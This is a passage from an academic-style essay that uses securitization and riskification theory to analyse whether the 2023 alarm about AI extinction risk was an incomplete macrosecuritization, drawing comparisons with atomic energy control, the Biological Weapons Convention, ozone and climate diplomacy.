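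Sears looked at ten attempts, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists four of them as at least partly successful: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. Ten cases are too few to show how much each variable matters, especially since the variables influence one another. For example, a leader surrounded by generals is likely to worry about rivals. But the four successes show that great powers can cooperate despite their rivalry, since all four date at least partly from the Cold War.

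### The atomic bomb, 1942–1946

Some of the scientists who knew about the atomic bomb saw early on that it might endanger everyone. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about jointly controlling the bomb before anyone had used it, but they refused.

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the idea gained official support. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but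 only once the system was working.

Baruch's proposal was a full securitizing move on behalf of humanity. He spoke for a great power, said that everyone's survival was at stake, and asked states to surrender control over the most powerful weapon ever made. The Soviet government answered that states should first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of them American. Neither side would go first, and by the end of 1946 the negotiations had effectively failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

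Sears classed the case as a failure, and all three of his variables help to explain it. Only one country had the bomb, and its main rival intended to end that monopoly. *Against Aschenbrenner* treats this imbalance as a key reason for the collapse, and adds that officials who favoured national securitization outmanoeuvred the scientists at home. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work. Its summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says of the leaders that President Harry Truman was "only half persuaded" of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

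The 2026 article adds that the great powers may agree about a danger and still do nothing, because they agreed too late. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most of them agreed that it did, governments had built alliances and military plans around it, and it had become hard to give up. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects.

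Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find a deeper obstacle in the same negotiations. Saying that a weapon could end humanity implies that humanity's time may be limited, but the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that political life will go on indefinitely. Policymakers therefore tend to "eternalize" a danger, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. Nuclear deterrence is a good example, since its supporters propose to manage the bomb permanently.

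If rivalry is the main obstacle, as Sears thought, macrosecuritization should become easier when rivals have less to fear from each other. A calmer period should help much less if the obstacle is the system of states itself.

### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

The Biological Weapons Convention offers some support for Sears. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, warning that they could cause global epidemics. The Soviet Union, which had wanted a single treaty for both kinds, changed its position in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. In its preamble the parties declare that they act "for the sake of all mankind".

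Conditions for an agreement were better than in 1946. The two superpowers had roughly comparable nuclear arsenals and were already negotiating limits on them, so neither had much reason to fear that giving up biological weapons would upset the balance. Nixon's advisers also doubted that these weapons were much use to a country with nuclear ones. The great powers had failed to agree on the atomic bomb, but this time they reached an agreement and banned a whole category of weapons.

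The agreement had a serious flaw in that it included no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then violated it on a large scale. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* nevertheless makes a fair case that the ban did some good. Scientists could not admit to working on such weapons, and only one state, Syria, had claimed in recent years to have them. The ban probably made biological weapons less important in world affairs, though nobody can say how many states would otherwise have built them.

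The case is weaker evidence for the power of appeals to humanity. If biological weapons offered the United States little military advantage, Nixon did not have to choose between protecting humanity and protecting the country. The bomb was different because giving it up would have meant losing a large advantage. A sceptic could conclude that macrosecuritization works when states have little to give up.

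Lewis-Jones takes a similar view of nuclear weapons, arguing that states will protect humanity only if they come to see doing so as part of their own national security. He thinks the two aims ultimately coincide, because a nuclear war would destroy the states that deterrence is supposed to protect. Leaders can still see the aims as opposed, as Sears showed they often do. But if Lewis-Jones is right, advocates would be more likely to change leaders' minds by persuading each government that the danger threatens its own country than by asking it to put humanity first.

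Vuori gives another reason for caution about the most sweeping claims. He compares campaigners who warned that nuclear weapons could end civilization with the "humanitarian initiative", whose members stressed what such weapons do to human beings. That initiative led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and Vuori judges its narrower claim to have been more effective. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so neither approach has persuaded the great powers.

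### Who speaks for humanity

Sears wanted people to treat threats to human survival as matters of security. Hobson and Corry accept that the dangers may be grave but doubt that "humanity" is a neutral referent object. The word covers people who differ greatly in how much they contributed to a danger and how much they would suffer from it, and speaking of a single threatened species hides those differences. In the past, people who spoke for humanity or civilization also often excluded those they called savages.

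Their other main objection is to Sears's assumption that the logic of protecting something from threats to its survival is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content", and so would work for a species as it does for a state. Hobson and Corry reply that this logic grew out of a particular history, that of sovereign states claiming exceptional powers in the twentieth century, and that applying it to the whole planet may bring secrecy, surveillance and emergency rule with it. They point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which led him to consider the possibility of global surveillance and preventive policing to stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology.

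They fear that a small security elite would decide what humanity needs, and that the interests of the most powerful states would be mistaken for everyone's. People can claim to speak for humanity without being elected to do so. Vuori has the related worry that macrosecuritizers often try to hide who is speaking, which lends moral weight to narrow interests.

Sears (2020) had part of an answer in an article also called *Existential Security*, which set out a framework that keeps the idea of protection but changes the means. The framework relies on mutual restraint and resilience, gives responsibility to both states and global institutions, and takes account of future generations. Sears also warned that treating dangers to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse, so he was not proposing that one government's security service protect the whole planet.

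The reply is stronger on methods than on the question of who decides. Mutual restraint limits what states may do, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows that governments can act in humanity's name without creating a world police force. But the lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat. A reliable ban on a dangerous technology requires some intrusion. Baruch's plan would have made cheating harder, but it would have required an authority with the kind of reach that Hobson and Corry distrust.

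Sears's critics can find their best argument about who decides in his own theory. If the great powers determine whether a macrosecuritization succeeds, a handful of governments will decide what counts as a threat to humanity and which measures everyone must accept. The people most exposed to the danger may have no say. Sears was describing how the world works and did not claim that this was fair, but an advocate who relies on his theory has to explain how the rest of humanity would be heard.

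### A test for macrosecuritization

Neither Buzan and Wæver nor Sears left a checklist. The one below combines their ideas and separates three stages that are easy to confuse.

| Stage | What an observer must find | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Move | A speaker with a reasonable claim to be heard says that something threatens the survival of humanity, rivals included, and asks for an extraordinary measure | A warning without a measure, or a claim that one's own side must win for everyone's sake |
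| Partial acceptance | Governments adopt the claim as their own view and act because of it, but the great powers disagree or hold back the extraordinary measure | A debate or a summit alone, or a policy that governments had already planned for other reasons |
| Success | The great powers agree that the danger threatens everyone, put it ahead of their rivalry and adopt extraordinary measures that also bind themselves | A joint statement that costs none of them anything |

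An incomplete macrosecuritization reaches the second stage and stops there. Sears's term "failure" is broader, since it covers both a warning that every government ignored and one that several governments partly accepted. Atomic energy is an example of the second kind. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created the Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. Governments had accepted much of the warning by then, but the United States and the Soviet Union had not reached an agreement.

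In the table, success means acceptance and action, as it does for the Copenhagen School. Sears also required that the measures reduce the danger, but that is best treated as a separate question. Otherwise, anyone who disagreed with Sears about the size of a threat would also have to disagree about whether governments had accepted it.

Priority is the hardest part to observe, because leaders often call several things their highest priority at once. Sacrifices are better evidence. A government that gives up a weapon it wants, or lets foreign inspectors into its laboratories, shows that it ranks the common danger above some national advantage. By this measure the Biological Weapons Convention is a doubtful success, since the United States gave up little it valued and the Soviet Union secretly kept its weapons program.

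The verdict can also change as evidence comes out. When the convention came into force in 1975, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the superpowers had reached a consensus and that the ban bound them both. President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge until 1992 that the Soviet programme had continued.

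## Reading 2023 as an incomplete macrosecuritization

The argument that the 2023 alarm was an incomplete macrosecuritization has four premises:

1. Speakers with a reasonable claim to be heard said that AI threatened humanity as a whole.
2. Some governments accepted part of what they said.
3. The great powers did not agree on extraordinary measures.
4. A competing account, in which the nation needed protection from a rival's AI, stood in the way of agreement.

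Someone who thinks rivalry had little to do with the outcome can still call 2023 an incomplete macrosecuritization, but needs another explanation for why the process stopped where it did. Buzan, Wæver and Sears developed the theory before these events, so the argument as a whole applies their work to a later case.

### Sears on AI before 2023

Sears's dissertation covers AI from 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of uncontrollable AI to a wide readership. Sears counted the case as a failure and found that states had treated AI as a route to national supremacy. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge writes in *Nathan Sears* that Sears saw AI, climate change, biodiversity loss and the control of atomic energy as dangers on which the great powers had not agreed.

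Public statements from those years fit his view. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Sears finished the dissertation just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when hardly any head of government had spoken of extinction from AI. Belfield, writing in 2023, could only ask what Sears would have thought of the new warnings and of proposals for an atomic-energy agency for AI. Sears left the title of a planned paper, "Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics", which echoes a book by the political scientist John Mearsheimer. Mearsheimer argued that states compete for power because no higher authority can protect them. Sears may have expected rivalry to prevail again, though a title is weak evidence of that.

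The year 2023 therefore tests his theory on events he had not seen. The claim that AI endangered humanity gained far more support than before, and the great powers still did not agree, much as he would have predicted. But predicting failure was fairly safe, because six of the ten attempts he studied, AI among them, had already failed.

### Who spoke for humanity

There is strong evidence that credible people named humanity as the thing under threat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the Center for AI Safety's statement and stress that many of the experts who signed it were independent of the industry. They see this as a reason to take the danger seriously even if one thinks the fears are probably unfounded.

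In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman gives another reason why the company heads' signatures matter. AI companies have already acknowledged in public that their products might endanger humanity, so it would be harder for them to spend years casting doubt on the danger, as oil companies did with climate change.

Futerman also thought AI would be easier to macrosecuritize than climate change. A moratorium on the most advanced systems is a simple solution that would affect relatively few people, whereas cutting emissions requires long-term change across whole economies. The people worried about AI were also better funded than the atomic scientists of the 1940s. Most of those scientists began to campaign only after the Manhattan Project, when they had lost much of their access to power.

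This reading is weakest on the measures demanded. In 1946 Baruch, speaking for the United States, asked states to surrender control of atomic energy. Nobody with comparable authority asked for anything comparable in 2023. Most of the people who wanted a pause held no office, and von der Leyen, who did, asked only for ordinary policy. A strict analyst could conclude that all the parts of a securitizing move were present in 2023 but that no government combined them.

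### What governments accepted

Britain provides the best evidence of acceptance. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce, largely to build the country's own capability in large AI models. Over the following months ministers turned it towards safety, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. This change of purpose is stronger evidence than a speech would be, because the government had already planned to use the money for something else. In August, Hobson and Corry noted that references to existential risk were multiplying in politicians' language, policy reports and white papers.

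However, Britain is not a great power by Sears's measure. The United States is, but its acceptance is harder to interpret. Biden's executive order based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Using it on software companies was unusual, which suggests that officials saw more than an ordinary regulatory problem. But the rule covered models that posed a serious risk to national security, the national economy or public health, and it did not mention human survival.

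The same rule could therefore count as partial acceptance of the warning about humanity or as national securitization, and the officials who wrote it may have had both in mind. Unless records of their discussions become available, the premise that governments accepted part of the claim rests mainly on the British case.

### No agreement, and no proposal to reject

The great powers did not agree on extraordinary measures. None of them stopped its companies from training larger models or let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which required neither measure. Russia, the other great power on Sears's list, did not attend the summit.

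But in 1946, months of negotiation over two rival plans showed exactly where the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed. In 2023, no government formally proposed a moratorium or a binding inspectorate to the others, so although the great powers did not agree to such measures, we do not know whether they would have refused them.

This makes "incomplete" a better description of 2023 than of the atomic case, because the process stopped before anyone had to refuse. It also weakens the claim that rivalry was responsible, since the clearest evidence that two rivals cannot agree is a failed negotiation, and nobody negotiated over these measures in 2023.

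### The national account before 2023

The competing account was already well established when the first letter appeared. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes a warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, that "America's technological predominance" was under threat. The commission called this predominance the backbone of the country's economic and military power.

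The US government then acted on a similar view. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. It said China could use such chips to build advanced weapons and improve military decisions. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

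The restrictions cost American companies sales in one of their largest markets. In Sears's terms, this was a sacrifice for national security, and the government made it five months before anyone asked for a pause. The department tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, two weeks before American and Chinese officials met at Bletchley Park.

Timing alone does not prove that the national account blocked the other one, but some opponents of a pause linked the two themselves. In April 2023 Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed a six-month pause because it would simply benefit China. He was no longer in government, but he had led its main inquiry into AI and security. His objection closely matches Sears's theory because he put fear of a rival ahead of the case for restraint.

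The chip controls show where the government's priorities lay, but by themselves they do not amount to a complete national securitization. The United States has restricted exports of sensitive technology since the early Cold War, so a new restriction could be ordinary policy in a field where officials have long had wide powers. Officials also named specific military uses and did not claim that the country's survival depended on the outcome.

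*High vs. Low AGI* (Max 2025; AGI is artificial general intelligence) describes export controls as an attempt from above to impose strategic thinking on a commercial field. The success of such attempts depends on their audiences. When American officials present European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, European companies that have had good experience with that hardware may not believe them. Max considers the outcome uncertain.

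The European Union securitized chips for a different reason. Farrand argues in *Promising security, delivering dependency* that it successfully presented access to semiconductors as an existential matter, but that the urgency of this claim conflicted with the years needed to build factories. In this account, the danger for Europe was depending on others for chips, while for Washington it was a rival getting them. A government could therefore treat chips as a security matter without adopting the American view of a race.

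### Futerman's case against "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, stated the national account unusually plainly. Futerman applied Sears's theory to the essay the following month in *Against Aschenbrenner*. He compared how often "national security" and "humanity" appear and examined the seven uses of "existential". Only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three describe an "existential race" with China.

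Aschenbrenner wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He worried most that China or another adversary would steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of an AI able to do AI research. Futerman points out that people who warn on behalf of humanity usually present superintelligence itself as the enemy, whereas Aschenbrenner presents China as the enemy.

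Futerman argues more broadly that writing of this kind helps create the race it describes. A government that believes its survival depends on being first will race even if nobody is racing against it. He cites the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed, and the Cold War, when American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

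Aschenbrenner had a serious argument for racing. A country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it, slowing down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, and could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. A country only just ahead would have no lead to spare. He briefly dismissed a pause as "clearly not the way".

Futerman replied that a government would find it hard to use the lead to slow down, because it can mobilize for such a project only by treating AI as a matter of national survival, and it would have to stop thinking that way first. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes China would not attack to stop the United States from getting ahead, and that an American government would care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose.

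The dispute depends on whether leaders who see a rival as a mortal threat can still restrain themselves. Futerman's examples suggest that they find it difficult, but there are counterexamples. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield calls the control of anti-ballistic missiles an excellent case of great-power consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those defences in 1972, while each still saw the other as its main enemy.

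The essay is limited as evidence about 2023 because it came out the year after and its author held no public office. Futerman himself noted that an *Economist* article on "situational awareness" did not name Aschenbrenner. But official bodies did make similar proposals. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same national-security language in leading AI companies' submissions to the US government.

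It is less clear that China told the same story. Rendall and colleagues do not see China publicly talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it later relaxed some chip controls.

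If they are right, the power of domestic securitizing actors is the variable in Sears's theory that best fits AI. The obstacle in 2023 would then have been mainly inside the United States. Advocates of restraint would have had to persuade the US government before they could find out whether the Chinese government was willing to agree.

### Can the national account lead to restraint?

Sears treated national and humanity securitization as competitors, but some writers on AI have tried to argue for restraint on the basis of national interest. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A state that is falling behind may see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its existence and attack before the rival can finish it. If so, a government that cares only about its own country has a reason not to start the race.

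Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety when it published the May sentence, moved in a similar direction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that AI's dangers were best handled through "a national security lens". The three expected states to deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

The remedy resembles nuclear deterrence. It might slow a project down, but each state would hold back because it feared the others, without any shared commitment to protect humanity. If the threats were no longer credible, the restraint would probably end. Macrosecuritization on Sears's model requires a more durable basis for restraint, an agreement that the danger itself matters more than the rivalry.

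*A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 article in the Harvard International Review, treats the rivalry between great powers as part of the danger to humanity. It opens by warning that everything may die much sooner than expected if the world cannot manage their race to build superhuman AI. A reader who accepts this does not have to choose between worrying about China and worrying about AI, because competition with China is part of what makes AI dangerous. But the case for restraint still requires that reader to believe China would show restraint too.

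### Explanations that do not start from rivalry

Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* builds on Sears but begins with the early doubt about whether nuclear weapons threatened everyone, which lasted until states had come to depend on the bomb. Similar doubt was widespread in 2023. In a survey that year of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, only 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Sunak was among the leaders most open to the warnings, yet he said in October that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk of extinction. He sounded rather like Truman in 1946, who was only half persuaded. If the most sympathetic leaders were only half convinced, the great powers might have done little even without their rivalry.

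Rendall has a second explanation for inaction. Nuclear deterrence seems to make major wars rarer, but if it fails, the war will be far worse. People alive today get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians believe a nuclear war could well kill them, but most do not name it among their country's biggest problems, because it seems distant and they see nothing they can do about it.

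He says only that the same features may "possibly" apply to AI. He borrows an image from the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them much richer, but the ladder explodes at the top and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. Each further step can seem worthwhile, at least to someone who cares little about the future.

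A sceptic could answer that the risk of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist, whereas superintelligence might be a danger that humanity has to get through only once, after which well-designed systems would remain safe. Rendall doubts this, because making AI safe may be a long and untidy process and success may not last. In joint work, he and his co-authors take the nuclear comparison further, warning that an apparent success could make governments as complacent about AI as they are about deterrence. Neither work uses these ideas to classify the events of 2023.

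Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, reaches a similar conclusion without securitization theory. He argues that states are least able to cooperate on a technology when it is new, because of uncertainty and unequal capabilities. Cooperation should become easier with time, but by then societies have come to rely on the technology and are less willing to change it. For AI, this would mean that 2023 was an unpromising moment for an agreement, but also that waiting for a better one would make AI harder to change.

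Uchaev and Kvartalnov, of MGIMO University in Moscow, do not mention AI, but their idea of "eternalized" threats could be extended to 2023 by pointing to the regular summits, expert panels and testing institutes that governments preferred to a moratorium. These all rest on the assumption that advanced AI will be around for a long time and that states will go on managing it.

Their second case study, climate diplomacy from 1987 to 1992, is a useful test of Sears's argument because rivalry between Washington and Moscow was fading in those years. In 1988, participants at a conference in Toronto warned that the consequences of changing the atmosphere could be second only to those of a global nuclear war, much as the May sentence later compared AI with nuclear war. They also called for cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about a fifth by 2005. Yet the climate convention that governments signed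 in 1992 contained no binding cuts, and superpower rivalry cannot explain much of that result.

The same years are also hard for Uchaev and Kvartalnov to explain. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, despite the system of sovereign states that is supposed to prevent such agreements. Industry could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, while nothing comparable could replace coal and oil. Cost may therefore explain the difference, though neither theory puts it first. If so, a halt to advanced AI was always going to be difficult in 2023, because governments and companies expected large gains from the technology.

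Lewis-Jones adds a psychological obstacle. States want "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are, and he argues that nuclear powers resist disarmament partly because the weapons have become part of their identity. He discusses only nuclear weapons. The argument would fit the AI of 2023 less well, because the most advanced systems were new and belonged to companies. However, a government that prides itself on technological leadership could develop a similar attachment to AI.

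These explanations lead to different expectations. If rivalry stopped the process in 2023, better relations between Washington and Beijing should restart it. If doubt was the obstacle, clear evidence of danger should have more effect, as long as it comes before governments and economies depend on the technology. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, neither change would be enough, because even friendly and well-informed governments would prefer to manage AI indefinitely. The events of 2023 fit all three explanations, because relations were tense, experts were divided and governments were strongly attached to sovereignty.

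### Incomplete or over?

Calling a macrosecuritization "incomplete" suggests that it may still be completed. A critic can object that this makes the label impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a failed process needs more time. The objection is partly right, and answering it requires separating a description of what has happened from a forecast of whether the process will be completed.

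"Incomplete macrosecuritization" is an accurate description of December 2023 only if at least one government had accepted part of the claim that AI threatened humanity and acted on it. If historians found that British ministers had wanted the safety institute only to attract investment, and that American officials had written the reporting rule only with China in mind, there would be little evidence of even partial acceptance, and 2023 would look like a failed securitization.

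The forecast that the process is still under way needs separate evidence, and an analyst should say in advance what would count against it.

| What to look at | Signs that the process continues | Signs that it is over |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | Governments keep describing a danger to all of humanity in their own documents | They drop the subject, or speak only of what a rival might do with AI |
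| Proposals | A government formally proposes limits that would also bind itself | Only campaigners still ask for such limits |
| Support | Acceptance spreads from early supporters to the great powers | Early supporters withdraw or remain alone |
| Sacrifices | A great power gives up an advantage in AI that it wants to keep | Great powers build their military plans and economies around advanced AI |

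No single sign is decisive. A new president might stop mentioning extinction while officials continued to negotiate. Formal proposals and sacrifices deserve more weight than language, since a government can change what it says without giving anything up.

The analyst also needs a deadline, and earlier cases provide a rough guide. Negotiations on Baruch's plan had effectively failed within about six months. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature less than four years after Britain's proposal, and governments signed the ozone agreement two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, ten years after Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations.

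Ten years is therefore a generous limit. If no great power has formally proposed binding limits on advanced AI by March 2033, a decade after the first letter, the process that began in 2023 will have failed, even if somebody later starts another. It could fail sooner, as the attempt to control atomic energy did once both sides had committed to building bombs.

Sears would not have waited for the deadline, because he defines failure by whether states have done enough to reduce the danger. He already counted AI as a failure while dating the case from 2014 "to present", so a process can be both failing and unfinished under his definition. People who call 2023 a failure in Sears's sense may therefore agree about every event of the year with those who call it incomplete.

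## Riskification and the turn to risk management

During the 2023 alarm about AI, governments founded testing institutes, wrote reporting rules and commissioned expert reviews. Calling the episode an incomplete macrosecuritization means judging it by measures that governments did not adopt, which makes these steps look like half-measures. With Olaf Corry's concept of riskification, they can be understood as a different kind of response with its own aims.

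### Causes of harm and conditions of harm

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many security scholars came to think that risk was becoming the new security. They argued that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against hypothetical dangers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, replied that this conflated two kinds of politics. He defined a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible. He developed the distinction by rereading work that claimed politicians had securitized climate change.

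For example, a river about to burst its banks is a threat, and a mayor may call in the army and clear the streets by force. Houses on the flood plain, neglected dykes and a warming climate, by contrast, are conditions that make floods possible. They pose no immediate danger and an army cannot remove them, but a government can change its building rules and strengthen its dykes over many years. Corry calls this "second-order" security politics because it deals with the conditions that make a danger possible.

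*Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius 2025), a Vilnius University dissertation on the European Union's AI policy, compares securitization and riskification element by element. Both start with speech acts by people in authority, and both have a referent object. Securitization aims to defend that object against an enemy or other outside danger. In riskification, the object itself has to change because its safety depends partly on its own weaknesses, so Corry calls it a "governance-object". For example, a town on a flood plain is in danger partly because of where people built it, so officials govern the town as well as the river.

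Riskification also replaces extraordinary action with a governance programme, which can include laws, guidelines, standards and routine cooperation. Officials use the programme to reduce the danger and keep it manageable, since they do not expect to remove it. They plan much further ahead than they would in an emergency. A state of emergency should end when the enemy is defeated, but an agency that manages a flood plain keeps working because the risk of flooding remains.

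AI fits part of this scheme well. The March letter's signatories asked for a pause of at least six months, whereas a testing institute has no natural end date. The governance-object is harder to identify. The warnings were mostly about humanity, but governments set out to govern the source of the danger, AI models and the companies that make them. Only a few policies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, addressed humanity's own weaknesses. Such screening makes it harder to build a biological weapon with or without AI. A defender of the riskification reading could reasonably answer that AI companies belong to the society at risk, just as the factories that warm the climate do, though this stretches Corry's idea.

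### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Mark Rhinard and colleagues turned Corry's distinction into a three-way scheme in a 2024 article on how countries adapt to climate change. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted the scheme for AI. The last row of this version adds hypothetical AI policies to show how the categories differ.

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Politicization |
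|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers present the problem | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm to something governable | Something people can measure, adjust and adapt |
| What they propose | Defence against an external threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest overall benefit |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |
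| A hypothetical AI policy | Security services close laboratories that train large models | Developers must stop well short of the level at which tests suggest danger | Ministers drop a testing rule because it costs too many jobs |

The safety margin is the most useful part of the scheme because it separates risk politics from ordinary politics. An engineer who designs a bridge to carry several times its expected load has accepted a margin and will not reduce it each year to save steel, whereas a minister engaged in ordinary politics would ask every year whether the extra steel was worth the money.

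Governments can still spend a lot of money on problems they treat as risks. Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, found signs of riskification in Dutch preparations for floods, but not for heat and drought. Dutch flood protection has its own law, its own commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year. This is a counterexample for any campaigner for strict limits on AI who assumes that risk management is always weak. However, the Dutch built much of this system after serious river floods in 1993 and 1995, and no comparable AI disaster had happened by 2023.

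Riskification also has political drawbacks. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) compares climate adaptation in Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen. The four cities managed risk in different ways, but in all of them technical experts did much of the work and the wider social questions were overlooked. Barquet and colleagues also warn that officials who describe danger as present everywhere and every day may justify controls over the whole population.

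### Two meanings of "existential risk"

Mees and Surian worked from a list of words in which "risk", "probability" and "precaution" indicate riskification, while "existential", "survival" and "emergency" indicate a threat. The phrase "existential risk" therefore counts once toward each.

The confusion arises because "risk" means something different in each field. People who study existential risk use the word for the chance of a bad outcome. Someone who says there is a 10 per cent risk of extinction gives an outcome and a probability, but not the conditions that make the outcome possible. Corry uses the word for those conditions. A speaker can therefore warn of the "risk of extinction" and mean that AI would kill everyone directly, which in Corry's terms is a threat.

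The word "risk" in the May sentence is weak evidence of riskification, because few readers would have noticed a difference if the sentence had called for mitigating "the threat of extinction from AI".

Scholars of riskification also disagree about whether a risk can be existential. Lingevičius places risk "below the threshold of existential". Thomas Diez and his colleagues, whose work Mees and Surian build on, think a risk can involve a long-term danger to survival as long as it is uncertain. No warning of human extinction could be riskification under Lingevičius's definition, but most of the 2023 warnings could be under the one Diez and his colleagues use.

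It is more informative to ask what a speaker identifies as the cause, what she wants done and how soon. The May sentence presents AI as the source of extinction and does not mention conditions such as commercial competition or weak oversight, which suggests a threat. But "mitigating" means making something less severe, which suggests risk management. The lack of a deadline or an emergency measure also suggests risk management. The sentence is too short to belong clearly to either category.

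The March letter is longer but also mixed. Its signatories blamed a condition, the race between laboratories, and this broadly fits Corry's theory of risk politics. But the immediate pause they wanted is closer to an emergency measure.

Official names are no better as evidence. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the institute's main work stayed the same. A researcher counting words would still record a shift towards security.

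### What twenty-five American texts show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells produced the most direct evidence on how people in the United States have framed AI. They divided their twenty-five texts into passages and labelled each with codes from a set of thirty, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

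Three of the government documents show the contrast best. Each figure is a code's share of all the codings in that document.

| Code | Biden's executive order (2023) | National Security Commission on AI (2019) | Congressional Research Service (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 42.24% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% | Not reported |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% | 43.7% |
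| Adversary | Not reported | 5.5% | 6.21% |

In the executive order, "regulation" outweighs "militarization" by almost thirteen to one, while in the commission's report "militarization" outweighs "regulation" by about three to one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the order follows a logic of risk and the report a logic of threat. They explain the difference mainly by the institutions' mandates, since a national security commission has reason to look for adversaries. They still class the order as securitization rather than ordinary politics, partly because it presents AI as a danger to national security. They judged only two of the twenty-five texts to be ordinary politics, including a September 2024 State Department statement that mentioned neither threats nor future risks.

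They also considered whether the president made a difference, because most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They are right to call this inconclusive, because the Congressional Research Service works for Congress, not the president, and one of the two Trump orders they discuss reads more like risk management.

Outside government, they found that most of the technical organizations treated humanity as the referent object. They class the May sentence as threat-based macrosecuritization because it names extinction, calls for urgent action and compares AI with dangers that have led governments to take exceptional measures. They class three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk-based macrosecuritization. The first, by Chinese and Western scientists, came out in October 2023, and the others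 followed meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In their view, these scientists described an existential risk but wanted governments to manage it without extraordinary measures.

This coding is hard to defend for the October statement. Its signatories asked for compulsory registration, monitoring and shutdowns. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves think such control would probably require securitization first. The May sentence contains no measures, yet they place it in the more drastic category. If measures matter more than vocabulary, the two labels should probably be swapped.

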